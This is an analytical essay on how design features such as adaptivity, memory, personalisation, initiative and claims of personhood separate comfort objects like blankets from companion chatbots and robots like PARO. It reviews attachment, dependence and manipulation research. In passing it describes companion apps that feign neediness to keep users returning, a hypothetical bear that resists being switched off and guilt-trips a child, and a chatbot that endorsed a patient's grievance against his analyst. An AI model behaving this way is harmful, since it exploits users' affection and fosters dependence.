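# Which design features turn a comfort object into a persuasive agent

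## Comfort objects, persuasive agents and five design features

A comfort object, such as a blanket or soft toy, is something a person turns to for reassurance that does nothing on its own. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called a young child's first treasured possession a transitional object, which the child experiences as neither wholly self nor wholly other. A persuasive agent is a system that interacts socially with people in ways that change what they believe, choose or do. Some toys, phone apps and chatbots now fall between the two, because people go to them for comfort but the products also answer, keep records and start conversations. The design of such a product may affect whether it merely comforts its owner or leaves the owner reliant on it or easier to sway. Five design features separate a teddy bear from a companion app, and researchers can add or remove each one to test its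 effect.

### One bear, five additions

Take an ordinary teddy bear. A girl sleeps with it, and it lies where she leaves it.

If the bear has a pressure sensor and a small speaker inside, it can hum when the girl squeezes it and stop when she lets go. This gives it adaptivity, meaning that its behaviour changes in response to the user. The hum follows the squeeze within a second, but the bear can also adapt over repeated use. After a few weeks, the software might detect that she squeezes longer when the hum is low, and gradually shift towards low hums. Over a longer period, the manufacturer might collect data from every bear it has sold and train the next version on the responses that kept children holding on. That version would be adapted to the reactions of thousands of other children before its new owner first held it. An experiment on the hum alone would reveal very little about the effects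 of that training.

The bear next gets a microphone, a language model and some storage. Memory means keeping information from earlier sessions and being able to use it later. On Tuesday the girl tells the bear that her hamster has died. On Friday she mentions the empty cage, and the bear's reply takes the hamster's death into account. (The drift towards low hums also left a trace in the software, but only as a changed setting that could not come up in conversation.) Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that this kind of memory changes what the user is responding to. A person at the 500th exchange with a chatbot faces a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the 10th, partly because of the person's own past behaviour.

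Personalisation means giving people different output because of who they are. The girl hears stories about hamsters, while the boy next door, who owns the same model, hears stories about trains. The information used for this may come from memory or from a profile, such as a form in which a parent typed the child's name, age and interests on the day of purchase.

With the features described so far, the bear waits for the girl to start an interaction. A bear with initiative acts without being asked. At seven in the evening it speaks first, playing a question about school, and when she reaches for the off switch it offers one more story. Initiative includes starting contact, asking unprompted questions and resisting the end of a conversation.

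The last addition, claims of personhood, requires a different script but no new hardware. These claims are statements or cues implying that the system has feelings, needs, a life or a mutual relationship with the user, as when the bear tells the girl that it was lonely while she was out. Adults encounter them in companion apps. One participant interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had an AI companion that constantly asked her for reassurance of her love, and participants described feeling responsible for their companions' emotional well-being. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* identifies a risk that users may come to feel obliged to tend bots programmed to appear needy and dependent on a daily visit. Some experimenters group such claims with warmth, humour and self-disclosure under the term "relationship-seeking".

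None of the five features requires all the others. A shop can personalise a letter to new parents from a profile, without any memory of an earlier conversation. A diary keeps a record of what its owner writes but doesn't tailor anything to them. An alarm clock has initiative but no memory or personalisation, and a motion-sensor lamp only adapts. An old pull-string doll that plays "I love you" makes a claim of personhood without any electronics.

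Companion apps, though, tend to combine several of the features, so their users' accounts are limited evidence about the effect of any one of them. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. They trace the feeling of a two-way relationship to replies that fit what the user has just said, continuity between conversations, and the impression that someone is at the other end. These are close to adaptivity, memory and claims of personhood. Posters who knew the companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief. But the team found its posts by keyword, and its scoring favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social trouble. The posts are good evidence that these experiences occur, but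 they don't show how common they are or whether an app without memory would have prevented any of the grief.

### What the features might do to people

Attachment is an emotional bond, shown by seeking closeness and by distress at separation, and it may be healthy. Psychologists often set a stricter standard. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarises classic attachment theory, under which a person wants to stay near the attachment figure, turns to it as a haven in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when parted from it. Liking a thing or using it every day does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

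Dependence is continued or growing reliance that the person finds hard to reduce, or that persists without matching benefit. A man who chats with an app for two hours every evening, enjoys it and could stop next week is not dependent on it, but one who can't get to sleep without using it for ten minutes might be. Engagement (minutes, messages, return visits) is therefore a poor proxy for dependence, though it is much easier to measure.

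Questionnaire scores can also be hard to interpret. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* measures dependence separately from hours of use and cautions against automatically reading a score on its scale as addiction or harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales adapted from addiction research may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence. On such a scale, a programmer who cannot work without a chatbot and a widower who cannot face the evening without one could get the same score.

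Persuasion changes what someone believes, chooses or does, and it may do so by giving good reasons. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgment instead of informing it. If the bear tells the girl that sugar damages teeth and she brushes hers, it has persuaded her. If it tells her that it will cry unless her mother buys it a winter coat, it exploits her affection and gives her no information about the coat. Neither process requires attachment or necessarily follows from it. A person can love a companion app and ignore all its advice, and a chatbot can change a stranger's mind in one short conversation without forming a bond.

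Researchers have often conflated these outcomes. Dolan was reporting on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues checked what earlier studies of robots and chatbots had measured. They ended up with 12 original studies, 10 of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that these do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the 12, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but feeling supported falls far short of the four conditions above. The review is limited because the records of its original literature search did not survive. The team had to verify its list of studies afterwards, and the list is not exhaustive. The review also does not rule out attachment, because studies that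 never tested for a secure base cannot show that people lack one.

Others think the case for addiction is already strong. A team at the University of British Columbia compared 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots, or feared that they were, with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports three main patterns: fantasy role-play, emotional attachment and constant information-seeking. Relapse and conflict indicate dependence much more directly than minutes of use do, so the posts deserve weight. But everyone in the sample had already raised the possibility of addiction, so the study cannot show how often ordinary use becomes addiction or which feature is responsible.

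### Computers as social actors

The study of persuasive machines predates chatbots. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change how people act, feel or think about something. An attempt requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas has not persuaded them. In Fogg's view machines have no intentions, so a persuasive computer's intent comes from the people who design it, the people who give it to someone else, or the users who adopt it to change themselves. One of Fogg's examples is Baby Think It Over, a computerised doll that requires care and is designed to teach teenagers how hard parenting is.

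Software that adapts is hard to classify by its designers' intent. A toy bear trained on thousands of children's reactions may end up playing whatever sentence best delays bedtime, even though no designer wrote that sentence or wanted the delay. A definition based on intent may exclude this case, which a definition based on the effect on the person would include.

Fogg also distinguished three ways for a computer to persuade. It can be a tool that makes something easier or supplies information, like a heart-rate monitor with an alarm that sounds when the wearer leaves a chosen zone. It can be a medium that provides an experience, like a museum exhibit that let visitors make hypothetical choices about sex and see how those choices affected their chances of contracting HIV. Or it can be a social actor that offers something like a relationship, as with a cartoon character on a CD-ROM who praised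 children for eating vegetables. Users seem to respond socially when a machine has animate characteristics such as a voice, plays an animate role such as coach or pet, or follows social rules such as greeting and taking turns, and the talking bear does all three.

The idea of a social actor drew on a series of experiments at Stanford, in which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues found that people apply social rules to machines they know to be machines. In the best-known study, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from students who used an identical machine in another room. The first group was polite to the computer, as people are when a teacher asks them in person how a lesson went, even though the program called itself "this computer",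 never "I", and used no language that suggested a self or emotions.

The result has not held up for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, where the original comparison had 10 in each group, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them, but also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers share data, in which case the participants may have been polite in both rooms. Either way, social cues from a device do not guarantee a social response. The early experiments are also an uncertain guide to today's products because, as Fabes and colleagues point out, they typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and retained nothing for later sessions.

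### How an experiment isolates a feature

If owners of a talking bear are lonelier than other people, the bear may have made them lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to buy one. Random assignment can separate these explanations. If chance decides who gets which bear, the groups will be alike on average in loneliness, age, temper and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the bears.

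Comparing a plain bear with one that has all five additions can't show which addition caused the effect. To isolate the effect of memory, the experimenter has to give both groups the same bear, with the same voice and language model, and switch memory off for one group. A factorial design goes further by varying two or more features at once and testing every combination.

In a hypothetical experiment, 400 adults who live alone each receive a talking bear for a month, with 100 randomly assigned to each of four groups. The invented figures give the share who find it hard to hand the bear back.

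| Invented data | No initiative | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 10% | 12% |
| **Memory** | 12% | 34% |

Memory alone adds 2 percentage points, and so does initiative alone. If the two effects simply added up, the group with both features would be at 14 per cent. It is at 34 per cent, and the extra 20 points are the interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one feature depends on the presence of the other. This may be because a bear that starts talking at bedtime is easy to ignore if it remembers nothing about its owner, and a bear that remembers a job interview is harmless if it never brings the subject up, but a bear that asks at bedtime how the interview went is harder to put down.

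A main effect is the effect of one feature averaged over the settings of the other. Memory adds 2 points without initiative and 22 points with it, so its main effect is 12 points, which describes neither situation. Two separate experiments, each adding one feature to the plain bear, would have made both features look harmless.

In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discussed the items with a computer, and ranked them again. Half were told that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team". Independently, half were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Every student saw the same text from the computer about the items, and the same formula always made its ranking differ from the student's own. Students told they would share the computer's evaluation moved their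 final rankings significantly closer to the computer's than the other students did (F = 10.80). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and a value near 1 or below indicates no detectable effect. The team label made no difference (F = 0.23), and there was no sign of an interaction between the two (F = 0.01).

The experiment measures influence cleanly. The machine behaved the same way for everyone, so the influence came from the experimenter's sentence about shared outcomes. The experiment provides no evidence about dependence, which cannot develop in a 50-minute session. Its sample of 56 people is also small for finding interactions. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so with equal groups its margin of error is twice that of a main effect, and detecting one of the same size takes four times as many participants.

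*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial. It randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The trial used separate measures of emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness and time with real people, and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Fabes and colleagues cite it as evidence that voice and topic influenced dependence, but the trial's own abstract does not support that claim. The trial did not test memory or initiative, so its null result does not show whether those features have an effect.

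The group with neither feature matters as much as the others. In the invented table, 10 per cent of its members found the bear hard to give back, and some people would feel the same about a bear with no electronics. Researchers who leave this group out will attribute to the software attachments that people would have formed to a plain cloth bear.

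## Security blankets and other objects that do nothing

Many young children become attached to a piece of cloth that has none of the five features. In *Security Objects*, the psychologist Richard Passman, who ran many of the experiments on the subject, reports that 60 per cent of American children have at least a mild attachment to a soft object and 32 per cent have a strong one. The figures come from *A Developmental Survey of Young Children's Attachments to Inanimate Objects* (Passman and Halonen, 1979), in which mothers rated the attachments of 690 children aged up to 63 months. The share of children with at least a mild attachment to a blanket was 8 per cent at three months, 60 per cent at 18 months and 16 per cent at 63 months.

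Rates in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden are similar, but some other places differ widely. Passman reports that 18 per cent of Korean children are attached to a blanket, but 34 per cent of Korean-born children living in the United States are. In rural Italy 5 per cent of children have such an object, compared with 31 per cent in Rome. Blankets are much the same everywhere, so the gaps probably reflect how families live, or how each research team defined attachment. Researchers comparing the users of two chatbots in two different populations could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of design.

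### Winnicott's account

Winnicott read his paper on these objects to the British Psycho-Analytical Society in 1951 and published it in 1953. The version of *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* in his collected papers (Winnicott, 1958) describes a boy who adopted the end of a blanket at five or six months and liked to tickle his nose with a loose bit of its wool. He named it "Baa". Whenever someone gave it to him, he sucked it and stopped being anxious, and if it was near bedtime he fell asleep within minutes.

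Winnicott lists seven qualities of a child's relationship with the object. The child assumes rights over it, though not total control. He cuddles it and mutilates it. It must never change unless he changes it, so a mother who washes it may destroy its value. It has to survive his love, hatred and aggression. It must seem to have some vitality of its own, perhaps by giving warmth or appearing to move. Adults can see that it came from the outside world, but for the child it comes neither from there nor from within, as a hallucination would. Lastly, it gradually loses its meaning.

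The sixth quality depends on adults agreeing never to ask the child, "Did you conceive of this or was it presented to you from without?" A parent put the blanket in the cot, and the baby made one corner of it into Baa. Winnicott thinks nobody should make the baby choose between those two facts. According to Caldwell's *A Discussion of Three Versions of Donald Winnicott's ‘Transitional Objects’*, Winnicott introduced the word "paradox" only in the last version of the paper.

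A healthy child's interest spreads from the comfort object to play, and eventually to art, religion and the rest of culture. The child neither forgets the object nor mourns it, and it ends up in what Winnicott calls limbo. For example, Angus, aged 11, had given a purple rabbit to his brother because it was "naughty" and kept falling off the chest of drawers, but he told Winnicott, "It still visits me."

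These are case histories, and people often misremember childhood attachments to objects. Passman cites a study in which 24 per cent of pairs of college students and their mothers disagreed about whether the student had ever had a special object. Winnicott also believed that transitional phenomena were universal. The Italian figures are evidence against this for soft objects, but he also counted tunes and babbling, which surveys about blankets would miss.

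### Blankets and mothers in an unfamiliar room

Passman and Weisberg tested the comfort directly in 1975 by observing young children in an unfamiliar playroom with their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy or nothing familiar. Children who were attached to their blanket played and explored more, and cried less, with it present than children who had the hard toy or nothing. For these children, the blanket worked as well as the mother. But children who were not attached to the blanket they brought adapted relatively poorly.

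The hard toy was as inert and familiar as the blanket, so neither quality is enough to comfort a child. Softness probably helps, since the infant monkeys in Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) spent far more time clinging to a cloth-covered figure than to a wire one. Yet softness did little for the children who had no bond with their blanket. By contrast, when Halonen and Passman (1978) observed 48 infants in a similar room for *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother for the One-Year-Old*, a pacifier generally led to more play whether or not the mother had rated her child as attached to it. Sucking may soothe almost any infant, but a blanket seems to comfort only a child who has a history with it.

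Passman's later work extended the result to other situations. In a 1977 experiment, a blanket helped children who were attached to one learn in a new setting. During a routine medical examination in their third year, attached children who had their blanket showed less distress and had lower heart rates and systolic blood pressure than those without it. Merely seeing the blanket can help, though the mother can be more effective in a more threatening situation.

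The playroom experiments tested two of the four conditions of classic attachment theory, comfort in distress and a base for exploring. On both, the evidence for blankets is therefore firmer than the evidence for chatbots in the review Dolan reported.

The bond also doesn't appear to signal a problem in early childhood. Donate-Bartfield and Passman studied 67 toddlers and found that attachment to a blanket was unrelated to how securely the child was attached to the mother (*Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets*, 2004). Miriam Sherman and colleagues compared 171 children aged 9 to 13 and found that those with a security object were no less independent or adaptable than the rest, according to Education Week (*Linus Vindicated ‘Blanket Habit’ Doesn’t Hurt, Study Finds*, 1981).

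### What the owner supplies

Many young children prefer their own security blanket to a seemingly perfect copy, which suggests that they value more than its texture and smell. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed young children a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy any object, while an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica. The children were less willing to accept a duplicate of an attachment object than of a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter refused to let the machine copy their special object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

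In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above an identical copy, but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. Hood and Bloom conclude that children can become attached to a particular thing regardless of its perceptible properties. A copy lacks the original's history. The child knows that history, but its only traces on the blanket are stains and wear.

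Children also give their toys a character. Gjersoe, Hall and Hood report that *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached*, as their paper is titled. Researchers can't randomly assign a child to love a toy, so it is unclear whether love leads children to imagine a toy's feelings or imagining those feelings deepens the love. Either way, the toy itself expresses no feelings. Angus had to invent them for his rabbit, whereas a companion app can display loneliness without the user imagining it.

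Some designers have started giving voices to things people already own. In *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (2026), participants talked with their own possessions through a conversational agent and disclosed personal and vulnerable matters, even though the prompts were positive or neutral. Researchers can't attribute those disclosures to the voice without knowing what people say to the same objects when the objects are silent.

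Adults keep comfort objects too. Live Science's *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets* describes a 1986 study of 230 school pupils, in which 21 per cent of girls and 12 per cent of boys still used their object at 13 or 14. Far more knew where it was (73 per cent of girls and 45 per cent of boys), which broadly fits Winnicott's limbo. *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base* (Keefer, 2014) presents evidence that possessions can increase adults' sense of security. Keefer's earlier thesis, *Attachment to Objects as a Compensatory Strategy* (2011), treats such bonds as compensation when other people fall short.

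Some adults rely heavily on comfort objects. *Adult attachment to transitional objects and borderline personality disorder* (2012) covers 80 people from the general community. Those with an intense current attachment to such an object were more likely to meet the criteria for borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and difficulty being alone. They also reported more childhood trauma and less supportive parents. The objects almost certainly didn't cause the trauma, but the correlation doesn't show whether they eased its effects or prolonged them. If heavy users of a companion app had similar histories, that alone would not show that the app's design was at fault, because the same pattern occurs with stuffed animals.

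### The argument from passivity

A blanket has no goals and collects no information about its owner, and its maker gains nothing when a child clings to it for an extra hour. The researcher Zak Stein thinks this passivity separates a teddy bear from an AI companion. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready* summarises a conversation in which he argues that a bear never talks back, simulates emotion or adapts its personality to maximise engagement. He says the child knows the bear is a tool for self-soothing while a parent is away, and a healthy child will always choose their mother over the bear. He also says AI companions replace the ability to self-soothe that the bear helps to develop.

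The claim that children choose their mothers over a security blanket "every time" overstates the evidence. *Preferences for Mothers and Security Blankets and Their Effectiveness as Reinforcers* (Passman and Adams, 1982) tested 100 preschool children and found only that they chose their mothers more often. Winnicott goes further and writes that a true transitional object is more important than the mother. He would also dispute that the child simply knows what the bear is, since his whole account depends on leaving that question unasked.

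A passive object can still be used to manipulate a child. Passman and Adams tested mothers and blankets as reinforcers, meaning rewards that can shape a child's behaviour, and a parent who holds back a teddy until the toys are tidied is using it this way. Passivity therefore offers narrower protection than Stein suggests. Someone has to be in the room to exploit a child's love of a bear, whereas a company can build the exploitation into a talking toy and sell it to thousands of families.

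More seriously, none of the blanket experiments varied passivity. They compared one inert object with another, with a mother or with nothing. The study that tested a robot seal both switched on and switched off comes closer. Most children give up their blankets by the age of five, but growing up, starting school or making friends might explain that. A therapist who commented on the Center for Humane Technology's summary suggested that a child with a bear is still surrounded by people who care for the child, while an AI companion often replaces those people. On that view, a talking bear might do little harm to a child in a loving home, while a neglected child might get little good even from a silent one.

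Winnicott's text contains a better argument for Stein's conclusion. In his account, a good mother adapts almost completely to her baby's needs at first, then less and less as the baby learns to cope with her failures. If close adaptation goes on too long, it resembles magic, and something that behaves perfectly is "no better than an hallucination". He describes addiction as a return to the early stage when nobody challenges the illusion. He was writing about mothers, so extending the idea to products is an inference. But the idea points to adaptivity as the risky feature, and predicts trouble from a chatbot that adapts more closely to its user every month.

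His list also raises a problem for claims of personhood. Nobody was supposed to ask whether the object is a person, but a companion that claims to have missed its user implies that it is, and a label stating that it is only software implies that it isn't.

### Chatbots as transitional objects

Several psychoanalytic writers nevertheless think chatbots can serve as transitional objects. Schimmenti and Costanzo (2026), in *Between echo and presence*, regard them as provisional companions with which people can reflect on themselves and rehearse ways of relating, though at some risk of dependence. *Relational Mediators* (2025) proposes "dynamic boundary objects" for psychotherapy, systems that adapt to the changing relationship between therapist and client. Because a human carer remains present, the therapist's objection about missing people largely does not apply to this proposal.

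The most detailed account comes from the analyst Xiaomeng Qiao, who describes two severely traumatised patients in *The Inner Negotiator*. After years of frequent sessions, M wrote ChatGPT long instructions for supporting him between appointments, and he relied on it most during Qiao's vacations. Sometimes the voice interface misheard him and gave a warm, confident reply to something he had not said, which left him feeling "hollowed out". Qiao sees this disillusionment as part of the process by which a child outgrows a teddy bear, and M's use did fall sharply in later months. N, who was early in treatment and came once a week, talked to a chatbot constantly and used it to confirm his belief that Qiao was failing him.

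Qiao attributes the difference to M's ability to observe himself from outside, not to the AI. But M had instructed his chatbot to question his impulses, and when he wanted to send a second email to someone who had not answered the first, it suggested that he wait. N's chatbot agreed that Qiao was the problem. So the two men's chatbots behaved differently, and their treatment differed too. M also said that without the chatbot's long-term memory "the connection is broken", so even the hopeful case gives some reason to think that a design feature strengthened the bond. Qiao concedes that analyst and patient may have idealised M's use of AI together.

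Ezra and Mishali (*AI & Society*, 2026) turn a similar idea into a general theory of the "Dynamic Transitional Object". In their theory, people who use a chatbot gain ability only if they work over its output until it becomes their own thought. If they skip that work, they only appear to gain ability. Ezra and Mishali hold that the user's stance, not the technology, decides the outcome, but they also describe a designed pull towards skipping the work. If designers can make that pull stronger or weaker, the technology also affects the outcome.

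Other analysts doubt that the comparison holds, and the American Psychoanalytic Association has published essays on both sides. A chatbot that always has an answer leaves its user little to invent, and *Latency, Containment, and Paced Intelligence* argues that everyday exchanges with AI increasingly provide resolution instead of transitional space.

To make his case, Stein would need to compare children with similar homes and similar bears, only some of which talk. Passivity would look like a real safeguard if the talking bears were still hard to give up at an age when most children have lost interest in blankets, and if their owners were worse than the other children at calming themselves without their bears. Supporters of the transitional view would have to measure users' stance before they start using a chatbot. Otherwise they can call the chatbot a transitional object whenever things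 go well and blame the user's stance whenever they don't. They would also need to show that people without an analyst come to use the chatbot less and manage better alone.

Winnicott's test is whether the object fades without being mourned. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, teenagers expressed guilt and grief over AI companions, which does not look like fading. But a child who loses a blanket may be inconsolable too, so a fair comparison would have to separate companions that people outgrew from those they lost.

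## A robot seal tested switched on and switched off

Researchers in Queensland gave some people with dementia PARO, a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, and gave others the same robot with its electronics disabled. The blanket experiments lacked this comparison.

### What the seal senses and learns

Takanori Shibata of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed the robot seal PARO partly for hospitals and nursing homes that refuse live animals for fear of allergies, infections and bites. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Sensors under the white fur detect touch, light, sound, temperature and posture, and motors move its eyelids, neck and flippers.

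*Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004) describes how the seal's software chooses its movements. Some are reactions, such as turning towards a loud noise. Others follow a daily rhythm that makes the seal sleep. The seal also moves unprompted, depending on internal states named after emotions. Each state is a number that changes with stimulation and decays over time.

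PARO's learning is simple. Its software gives stroking a positive value and hitting a negative one, and links each to what the seal was doing at the time. As a result, the seal gradually does more of what gets it stroked. It can also learn its name and words its owner often uses. But it makes only seal noises, so it can't mention last week's visitor, as a talking bear with memory could.

PARO therefore adapts, both immediately and over repeated use, and shows a little initiative. It also makes wordless claims of personhood. The trial's published plan, *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* (Moyle, Beattie and colleagues, 2015), lists surprise, happiness and anger among the emotions PARO can show, and states that it "will cry if it is not receiving sufficient attention". Its only personalisation is its gradual tuning to an owner.

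Disabling the electronics removes all of this at once. To isolate responsiveness, the researchers would have needed a third seal that moved and called at random, whatever its holder did. Learning probably contributed least to the results. Shibata lent the trial five seals, so many residents probably shared each one, and it would have had little chance to adapt to any of them.

### The seal on, the seal off and usual care

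In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues enrolled 415 people with dementia from 28 care facilities. They randomised whole facilities because residents of the same building might otherwise have come across each other's seals. Nine facilities (138 residents) received PARO, ten (140) received the disabled seal, and nine (137) continued with usual care.

On Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for ten weeks, an assistant gave the resident the seal, read out a short introduction and left them alone with it for 15 minutes. Earlier trials had used a person to encourage interaction, which made it hard to separate the robot's effect from the helper's. Assistants filmed selected sessions and the 15 minutes before each one, and coders measured how long residents showed each behaviour or emotion.

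The table gives the main results after ten weeks. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The team treated 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. Where there was no clear difference, the table gives p, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions had the same effect.

| Outcome | Seal on against seal off | Seal on against usual care | Seal off against usual care |
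|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (d = 0.61) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | More (d = 0.29) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference (p = 0.10) | More (d = 0.20) | No clear difference (p = 0.41) |
| Neutral mood | No clear difference (p = 0.68) | Less (d = 0.18) | Less (d = 0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference (p = 0.39) | Less (d = 0.12) | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |
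| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference (p = 0.68) | No clear difference (p = 0.34) | No clear difference (p = 0.72) |

Switching the seal on made residents look at it and talk to it more. It did not clearly make them happier or calmer, and it had no clear effect on anger, anxiety or sadness. It also did not clearly lead them to handle the seal more or use it more to engage with other people.

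In the pleasure row, the direct comparison between the two seals was inconclusive, though a small benefit from the electronics remains possible. The working seal did better than usual care and the disabled seal did not, but only the direct comparison tests the effect of the electronics. The staff ratings of agitation are even weaker evidence, because many care workers did not finish the forms.

In the first week of the ten-week trial, the pleasure score rose by 6.2 during sessions with the working seal and by 0.7 with the disabled one, a clear difference (d = 0.59). By week ten the rises were 2.7 and 1.5, a gap that chance could explain. Residents in both groups looked at the seal less as the weeks passed, but the gap between the groups persisted, with rises of 20.8 for the working seal and 8.5 for the disabled one in week ten. The electronics still held residents' attention after most of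 the extra pleasure had gone, which is a good reason not to treat engagement as a measure of benefit. Attention may still be worth something to people who, as Moyle and colleagues observed, otherwise mostly sat, slept or walked about aimlessly.

The working seal may also have had a drawback, since residents showed slightly more anger with it than with the disabled seal in week five (d = 0.22). In the videos, the anger in the two seal groups came from a few people and had various causes, such as an interrupted activity, other residents handling the seal, or an assistant taking it away.

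A smaller experiment with children produced a similar pattern. In *The influence of a socially assistive robot on mood, anxiety, and arousal*, Crossman, Kazdin and Kitt (2018) gave 87 children aged 6 to 9 a stressful task. Each child then interacted with a working robot, interacted with the same robot switched off, or waited quietly. The working robot increased positive mood more than the other two conditions. It made no difference to negative mood, anxiety or arousal, which the team measured through the stress hormone cortisol in saliva. The increase in positive mood is consistent with the first week of the PARO trial, since these children had only one session with the robot.

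When Wada and colleagues took the robot seal PARO to a Japanese day centre for five weeks, the elderly visitors reported better moods after sessions than before. The study did not compare PARO with a switched-off seal, so the improvement could have come from the soft fur, the company of other people or the break in routine.

### Movement, sleep and cost

For *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues had residents wear a motion-sensing armband for 24 hours at several points in the trial. After ten weeks, night-time walking had fallen by about 65 steps more in the working-seal group than in the disabled-seal group, and daytime physical activity by about 37 minutes more. The working-seal group's daytime steps had also fallen by about 269 more than the usual-care group's. The seal had no detectable effect on sleep.

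The researchers assumed that less movement partly reflected less agitation. That may be true of night-time wandering, but half an hour less daytime activity is not obviously good for a frail person. Many residents also did not wear the armband long enough, so the daytime analysis covered only 175 of the 415 participants and the night-time analysis 280. The study made 30 comparisons at week ten, covering five measures by day and by night across three pairs of groups. Three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

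*The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation* (2018) reports that, relative to usual care, PARO cost an extra $50.47 per resident and the plush version an extra $37.26. The extra cost per point of improvement in staff-rated agitation was $13.01 for PARO and $12.85 for the plush, which implies average improvements of about 3.9 and 2.9 points on a scale from 14 to 70. Neither improvement was statistically significant, so the similar costs per point do not support paying more for the electronics to reduce agitation.

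### Huggable, a bear with a hidden speaker

In *Huggable*, Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 54 patients aged 3 to 10 at Boston Children's Hospital to a plush teddy bear, an animated bear on a tablet or a robot bear. Unlike the residents in the PARO trial, the children could play for as long as they liked. Those given the robot played longest and talked most, followed by those given the tablet and then those given the plush bear. Children with the robot also moved more as the session went on, while movement in the other two groups stayed fairly level.

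Logan (2019), in *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children*, also reports more positive mood with the robot than with the plush bear. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, 92 per cent of the children who met the robot wanted to play with it again, compared with 63 per cent for the plush bear. These ratings probably overstate the robot's appeal, because the researchers excluded children who were afraid of it. In all, they excluded five of the 18 children assigned to the robot, the others because of technical problems or trouble with a sensor bracelet.

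The Huggable study also tested something different from the PARO study, because a person supplied the conversation in all three groups. In the robot and tablet groups, a hospital play specialist outside the room spoke through the device in a childlike voice. In the plush group, a specialist at the bedside worked the bear as a puppet, which is highly responsive in skilled hands. The robot and tablet groups also involved two specialists instead of one, although Jeong and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the bears or the bedside specialists spoke.

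The robot and tablet bears had the same voice and animations, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of a physical body. The robot and plush bears also differed in whether the child could see who was talking. That comparison cannot show what an autonomous bear would do. Emond, a researcher outside the project, told the journalist Lisa Rapaport that the study could not establish whether the remotely operated bears would work better than in-person contact, and that some outcomes had improved in all three groups.

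The specialists still saw a use for the plush bear. They thought it suited children who were too exhausted to talk, because the more interactive bears took more effort to engage with.

### Why the trials cannot settle dependence

These studies suggest that responsiveness attracts attention and may add pleasure at first. We can learn little from them about dependence, because other people controlled access to the robots. Residents in PARO's working-seal group had 25.8 sessions on average, or about six and a half hours over ten weeks. A resident who wanted the seal all evening was given the same amount of time with it as one who had lost interest, so neither could show growing reliance by using it more.

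Anger when an assistant took the seal away could be a sign of attachment, but Moyle and colleagues do not report how many people reacted this way. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the working-seal group showed no clear increase in anger, sadness or agitation compared with usual care. This is only mildly reassuring, because the video scores measured changes from one 15-minute period to the next and could have missed a resident who was unhappy all afternoon. Many participants also had severe cognitive impairment, and people who remember the seal between visits might miss it more.

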